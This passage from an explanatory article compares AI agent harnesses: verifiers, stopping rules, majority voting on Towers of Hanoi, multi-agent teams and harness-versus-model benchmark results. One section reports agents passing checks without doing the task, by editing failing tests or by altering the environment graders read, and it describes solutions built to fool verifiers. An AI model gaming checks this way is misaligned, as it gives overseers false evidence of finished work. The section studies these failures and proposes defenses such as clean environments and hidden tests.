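| The model can also open files and run code | 49.4 | 51.6 |
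| VeriHarness chooses one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness chooses one and corrects it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The official grader chooses the best of the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Gemini gained 6.7 points and Opus gained 11.7 on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. On Workspace-Bench Lite, where agents work with many related files, Gemini gained 8.9 points and Opus gained 6.8. Language models graded both benchmarks, so some of the gain could come from work that gets a higher score from a model without being better. But both models also gained more than four points on SpreadsheetBench 2, which compares the finished spreadsheet with a reference cell by cell.

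A verifier can therefore be useful even if it is the same model as the agent. Having evidence that the agent didn't use seems to matter more than being a different model. A fresh session that only read the ten attempts improved the average score by at most one point. This fits Advani's finding that models reading a conversation can hardly tell whether the agent did what it claimed. Access to the files helped, but the full set of checking procedures roughly doubled the gain. Removing the written guides eliminated about a third of VeriHarness's total gain, so part of the improvement came from human knowledge about where such work goes wrong.

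Requiring evidence also seems to protect right answers. On APEX-Agents, the session that challenged shared claims never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had got right. The auditors in Parashar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, turned many right answers into wrong ones.

Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. When ten attempts by Opus on APEX-Agents agreed on a claim, the claim was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one had the right answer in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. Agreement between attempts by one model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, and a majority vote can discard the right answer. Choosing between attempts raised scores by 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed and by 0.6 points where they all gave the same answer.

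A different model might catch more of these shared mistakes. Zhang, Han and colleagues didn't test one because they wanted to measure the effect of the harness separately from differences in model ability, but they cite earlier research showing that models from the same family tend to make similar errors. A builder who can make only one improvement should probably give the verifier access to the source files rather than add a second model.

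### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can pass a check without completing the task, for example by editing a failing test instead of fixing the function it tests. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because editing the test is one way to follow a harness instruction that only requires the test to pass.

*VerifierBench* includes 798 wrong solutions built to fool a verifier. Verifiers written by the 19 models accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of them, and GPT-6 Astra's accepted 7.4%. These rates measure how easily the verifiers can be fooled, but not how often agents try to fool them in real work. A verifier can also have a low rate because it is too strict. On tasks that depend on the state of a system, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of these wrong solutions, but only 23% of the correct ones.

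Checks written by experts can fail in the same way. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite a program that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. This was possible because the official graders used results from an environment the program could change. A harness can prevent much of this by running the final check in a clean environment, with original copies of the tests that the agent could never edit. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, since an agent can't tailor its work to a test it hasn't seen.

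Repeated attempts make a weak check more dangerous. Suppose each attempt has a chance a of being right, and a chance g of being wrong but passing anyway. If the harness keeps trying until something passes, the share of passing results that are wrong is

g / (a + g)

If each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct result that passes the check (a) and a 2% chance of producing a wrong result that passes (g), about 4% of passing results are wrong. On a much harder task, where a is 1% and g is still 2%, two thirds of them are wrong. After 50 attempts at the harder task, there is a 78% chance that at least one result has passed, so the builder will usually see a pass, but it will probably be wrong. If the task is impossible, every passing result is wrong.

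The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the check accepts every correct solution. Real agents read the error messages and adjust. This can raise the chance of a correct solution, but it can also teach the agent what the check tests for. Builders should be most suspicious of a pass that comes after many failures, and should have a person or a different kind of check examine it.

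### When to stop and what checking costs

A loop needs a rule for stopping when the verifier never passes the work. With the catch, repair, false-alarm and breakage rates (c, r, f and b) that decide whether self-checking helps, another round of checking is worthwhile when

(qcr − (1 − q)fb) × V > k

Here q is the chance that the current result is wrong, V is how much more a right result is worth than a wrong one, and k is the cost of a round of checking and repair. Suppose q is 20%, V is $100, the verifier catches 60% of errors with no false alarms, and the agent repairs half of the errors caught. The next round is then worth running if k is below $6. If that round finds no error, q falls to about 9%, and another round is worth running if k is below about $2.70.

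Another round of checking helps only if it looks for different errors. Rerunning the same test on unchanged code will normally give the same result, and asking the same model to reread the same answer adds little. A new kind of check is more useful, such as comparing a date function's output with a trusted calendar after the test suite has passed.

Nobody knows these rates exactly, so a harness needs simpler limits. It can stop when the verifier passes the work, when the same failure comes back after two or three attempted repairs, or when the budget runs out. In the last two cases, it should report the task as unfinished and show the remaining error. A repeated failure is also a good reason to check the test for faults, because agents often write tests that reject correct solutions.

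VeriHarness lets the model decide when it has checked enough, and the model can stop too early. In about 70% of the shared errors that survived its challenges, the model had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. A fixed list of things to check, such as every item the user requested, would make it harder for the model to stop halfway.

Agents can also use up their test runs too early. Yin and colleagues allowed up to 20 test runs for each verifier on the tasks that involved code or the state of a system. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 on 4 of these 127 tasks. At high effort it did so on 77, yet its score across all 222 tasks rose by only half a point. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, it ran out before writing the first version of the verifier, so it had no runs left to test it with. A harness can avoid this by reserving a few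 runs for the final version.

The cost of checking depends mostly on how much work the agent must repeat. Using VeriHarness with Opus 4.8 to choose among the ten attempts cost $3.92 per task, and correcting the chosen attempt as well brought the cost to about three times that. The attempts themselves cost more. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts by the two models, or nearly $4 each, which comes to almost $40 for a set of ten. A builder would therefore pay more than ten times the price of a single attempt for a gain of about six points. That may be reasonable for a report used to decide on a large investment, but it's hard to justify for routine work.

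Mechanical checks can also take a lot of computation. The Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final version, and a full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. The agents didn't have to wait for a full build after every change, because Prove2Me checked each theorem separately. The harness for the date module can likewise run the few leap-year tests after every edit, which takes seconds, and save the full test suite and a person's review for the finished patch.

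## What happens when context, tools and checks are changed together

Changing an agent's checks usually changes its context too. If the agent working on the date module runs the full test suite after every edit, and each run prints 8,000 tokens, the test output alone takes up 160,000 tokens after 20 edits. The harness can mask the older results, but then a verifier has no earlier result to compare when deciding whether the tenth edit broke the time-zone test.

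It is probably better to save the full output to a file, show the agent only the names of the failing tests, and have the harness pass the file to the verifier. A tool for looking up old results may not be enough, because models often don't use it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for recalling deleted tool results, but no agent called it in 36 of the 64 settings that included it.

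### How each change affects the others

Fan and colleagues built a simple harness and varied its context management, tools and planning one at a time. Some of these changes also affected how much checking the agent did. In a 32,000-token window without context management, most runs on SWE-bench Verified ended while the agent was still looking for the right code, and few got as far as checking a patch. Context management let runs reach that stage, although the researchers hadn't changed the checks.

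Tools can also include checks. In the same harness, the editing tool checked every Python file it changed for basic errors. Replacing the file tools with a plain shell also removed this automatic check.

A check can also miss an error because the relevant evidence never reached it. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to collect documents from several people. One person had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. The agent downloaded only the résumé, marked the declaration as missing in its register and sent an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the downloaded files and found nothing wrong. Its files, register and reminder were consistent, so only a comparison with the original messages would have exposed the mistake.

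Because of such dependencies, *OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats memory, verification, recovery and budget as one set of rules and tunes them together. Its agents did better on a simulated business task than agents that kept the starting rules. That comparison doesn't show whether tuning the rules together works better than tuning them one at a time.

### A spreadsheet agent with a separate check

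Dastidar, whose formula gives the effect of a check on the success rate, tested it on Leni, an AI business analyst. Dastidar founded the company that sells it. The study, published in July 2026, tries to separate the effect of checking from that of everything else in the harness. Its main test uses 400 spreadsheet tasks, and every cell in the answer area has to be right. Leni works through each task like this:

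1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook and saves it.
2. The office program LibreOffice recalculates all the formulas.
3. A separate piece of code reads the resulting values.
4. A small model, trained for this purpose, compares the values with the request.
5. If the small model flags a problem, Opus makes a correction and the check runs again, for at most two rounds.

The check gives Opus information it lacked. The library Opus uses to edit workbooks doesn't calculate formulas, so Opus can write a formula that looks right without ever seeing its result.

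| Configuration | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and scaffolding | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation check as well | 91.25% |

Of the 11 points gained, 9.5 came from the prompts and scaffolding and 1.5 from the check. The check ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the workbooks contained errors. It flagged 8 of those 40 (a 20% catch rate), and Opus repaired 6 of the 8 (a 75% repair rate). The check raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. With about 10% of workbooks wrong before the check, the formula gives a gain of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 points.

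The check's low catch rate limited the gain. If the check had flagged all 40 errors and Opus had repaired the same share of flagged errors, Opus would have rescued 30 tasks instead of 6.

The check's contribution also looks small because Dastidar counted it last. The bare model failed 79 tasks, and at the same catch and repair rates, the check would have fixed about 12 of them, adding 3 points instead of 1.5. The 89.75% configuration also included validation by the agent itself, so some of the gain credited to scaffolding may come from checking.

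Dastidar then had Opus compare the values instead of the small model, and the number of rescued tasks fell from 6 to 2. Dastidar attributes this to a model's tendency to defend its own work. But the small model had also been trained to check spreadsheets, and Dastidar didn't test a general model that had neither written the workbook nor received that training. The difference is also only four tasks, from a single run of each version. VeriHarness got useful checks from fresh sessions of the same model that had done the work, so a different model isn't always necessary.

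The overall gain is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. A company was testing its own product, and it took the 80.25% baseline from a public leaderboard instead of running the baseline again under the same conditions. The reported gain therefore compares a system with tools and several attempts at finding errors to a model that answers once.

Leni's other tests are less informative about the check. On GAIA, the system answered 75.2% of questions correctly, compared with an internal estimate of about 60% for the base model. The company had earlier reported 77.6%, but that figure mixed single attempts with the best of several. The check accounts for roughly one percentage point of the corrected score, measured against another estimate.

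In a test of 100 questions based on invented facts, Leni had to classify each claim before answering. With Opus 4.6, the share of questions in which it properly rejected the false premise rose from 87% to 97%. It also answered all 100 legitimate expert questions in a separate test, so it wasn't simply rejecting anything unfamiliar. This classification step was most of what the harness added here, and no outside program could have supplied the right verdict.

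### A million steps by majority vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took a much more extreme approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each model call a single step, almost no context and no tools, and had several calls vote on the answer.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. On each call, the model received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. Because the input left out the rest of the history, the model had no long record to search and no series of old mistakes to continue.

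For every move, the harness kept calling the model until one answer had k more votes than any other. To work out how reliable this is, let p be the chance that a call gives the right answer, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong calls give the same answer. Suppose k is 2 and the votes are right, wrong, right, right. The right answer wins, and this sequence has probability p³(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)³p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second.

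Every sequence that ends in a win for the right answer has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Each therefore has a mirror image that is less likely by the same factor, so

chance that right wins / chance that wrong wins = (p / (1 − p))^k

The two chances add up to 1, which gives the success rate per step:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power 1,048,575. If each call is right 99% of the time, a slightly larger lead makes an enormous difference:

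| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of completing all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

GPT-4.1-mini, the model used in the full run, had a lower error rate of around one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of three votes was enough to give the system about a 99.9% chance of solving the puzzle without an error, and it did. Models that cost more per token would have added thousands of dollars to the cost of the run.

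Voting costs little here because each step is a single move. If each vote covered 1,000 moves, two calls would have to get all 1,000 right before their answers could agree. By the paper's formula, voting with a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would then cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

### Where voting stops working

The calculation assumes that calls make mistakes independently and that every step has the same error rate. If the model is usually wrong about a particular step, voting makes the error more likely, and one such step is enough to ruin a million-step run. For example, when only 40% of calls are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time if the required lead is three votes and 2% of the time if it is ten.

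Such clusters of errors did occur. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were often a sign of confusion, and those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Rewording the prompt between votes might also help, but the researchers didn't test this.

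Most work is also much harder to divide than this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, everything relevant to the next move fitted in a few lines, and the harness could compare answers exactly. Nobody knows the steps for repairing the date module in advance. Two correct patches may share little text, so the harness couldn't count them as votes for the same answer without another check.

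Meyerson and colleagues describe early experiments in which agents also voted on how to split a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether many important tasks can be split this way. An ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi, so an agent with a code tool wouldn't need a million votes. The study is evidence that small steps and voting can overcome a model's error rate, as long as the steps are known and the errors are mostly independent.

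### Dividing work between several agents

Other systems divide a task between agents that each work on a larger part. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and the harness combined their results. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents discussed the task with one another. The fourth combined discussion with a central agent. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with.

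The study covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The changes in this table are relative, so a rise from 40% to 60% counts as +50%:

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 5 | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 3 | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Business workflows | 16 | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command line | 2 | 34% | +2% | −19% |
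| Software bugs | 7 | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 4 | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams of agents did well on financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depended on the one before. To make an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and spent much of its budget on messages about largely unnecessary work.

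Meyerson's system also divided a strictly sequential task, but succeeded. Each call received the complete state of the puzzle, and the harness used extra calls for voting. The agents in Kim's teams had to share what they knew through messages, within a fixed budget.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The table roughly fits this rule, except for the business workflows. The results for the command line and software bugs are less certain, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

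The study's conclusion about tools is weaker. It reports that coordination overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools, based on a statistically significant negative interaction between efficiency and the number of tools (p = 0.002). But single agents were more efficient than teams, so a negative interaction means that their advantage shrinks as tools are added, which is closer to the opposite of the stated conclusion. The paper also recommends a team for a task with 16 tools in its worked example. Each benchmark had a different number of tools, so the study can't separate the effect of tools from other differences between the tasks.

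The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central agent. These numbers are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Error amplification didn't significantly predict success once the analysis controlled for other factors (p = 0.66). A central check could plausibly keep errors from spreading, but this study offers little evidence of how much that helps.

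### Changing the harness or changing the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and checks, often affects results on long tasks more than the choice between comparable frontier models does. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the same harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when run in Claude Code.

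Zhang and colleagues also say their claim would be refuted by an experiment that varied both models and harnesses and found that the models made more difference. Later studies have come close to finding this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a harness with only a shell and no context management. They also repeated many runs unchanged to find out how much of any difference was due to chance.

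On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness did too. Changing the model altered 26%. Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that mostly used single runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares models and harnesses across many benchmarks.

| Evidence | Effect of changing the harness | Effect of changing the model |
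|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, cited by Zhang and colleagues | 9.5 points between two harnesses | 4.9 points across six models |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 points across five harnesses | 16.8 points across twelve models |
| Liu and Han, share of outcomes that changed | 13%, the same as a rerun | 26% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | – | A range 5.2 times as large as for harnesses |

These results depend heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers include. Six models of nearly equal ability will have similar scores. Liu and Han's models ranged from about 11 to 38 tasks solved out of 45, so their study doesn't strictly refute a claim about comparable models. A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also produce a large difference. In one study Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

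The evidence suggests that a builder who already uses a good harness will usually gain more by switching to a much better model than by switching to another good harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model Liu and Han tested in all three harnesses, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38.

### When a model and a harness don't suit each other

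Some pairings of model and harness can still perform poorly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on a larger set of 445 tasks, probably because the model sometimes reached the reply length limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended at the limit failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, OpenCode's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's.

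The harness can also affect cost much more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Claude Code puts about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a short list of tools can lead to a longer context. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and carried a growing history through all of them.

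Yao and colleagues compared seven harnesses with ten models on 274 office and software tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). But the share of tasks completed in full still varied by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

Some of that variation is chance, because each combination ran only once. If rerunning a harness changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's study, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would typically differ by about four points. The observed differences are larger, so the harness probably matters for finishing the last details of a task even with a strong model. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. This choice raised full completion by only about 2.6 points over using one harness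 for all models.

### Which parts strong models still need

Comparing complete harnesses can't show which parts a model could do without. Fan and colleagues tested this with three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3 and with Mistral-Medium-3.5. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in a 128,000-token window:

| Harness | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
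|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 25.2 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
| Without a written plan | 13.6 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Shell instead of separate file tools | 10.2 | 42.4 | 69.4 | 45.4 |

The smallest model lost about half its successes without a plan and more than half without file tools. The largest Nemotron did slightly better without either. It could combine several operations in one shell command, which cut the cost per task from $2.33 to $1.11. Planning still saved money for that model, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

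A builder can't tell from a model's high score which tools it needs. With the full harness, Mistral solved more tasks than the largest Nemotron, but its score fell 23 points when it had only a shell. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it did better with the shell alone than with the full harness.

Context management followed a different pattern. Averaged over the four models, it raised success by 35.7 points in a 32,000-token window and by 2.7 points at 128,000. Without it, a run ended when the window was full. Within the Nemotron family, larger models gained more from it. At 128,000 tokens, the average gain was about 0.2 points for the smallest model, 4 for the middle one and 6 for the largest. A stronger model loses more successes when the harness cuts runs off, because it could have finished more of them. In AdaCoM, stronger agents needed less compression but still had to stay within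 their context windows.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect of window size. Lewis tested a harness that shortened old tool results and warned the agent when it was repeating itself. In a window of about 20,000 tokens, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72 of 169 tasks with these changes and 43 without them. In a window of 262,000 tokens, the difference nearly disappeared. Lewis made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

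Better models therefore make some parts of a harness unnecessary, such as special file tools for a model that uses a shell well. A larger context window reduces the need for other parts. None of these experiments removed the whole harness, and their success rates mostly don't measure the value of limiting what an agent may do. A capable model with broad access can do more damage when it makes a mistake, so permissions don't become less important as models improve.

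A builder can find out which parts are still useful by removing them one at a time after each model upgrade, but a small test can easily mislead. Liu and Han calculate that a single comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Even a test of that size is worth rerunning. In one of their comparisons on the larger set, three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, one scored 3.4 points below another, a gap that would have looked like a real effect of the harness if the test had been run only that time.
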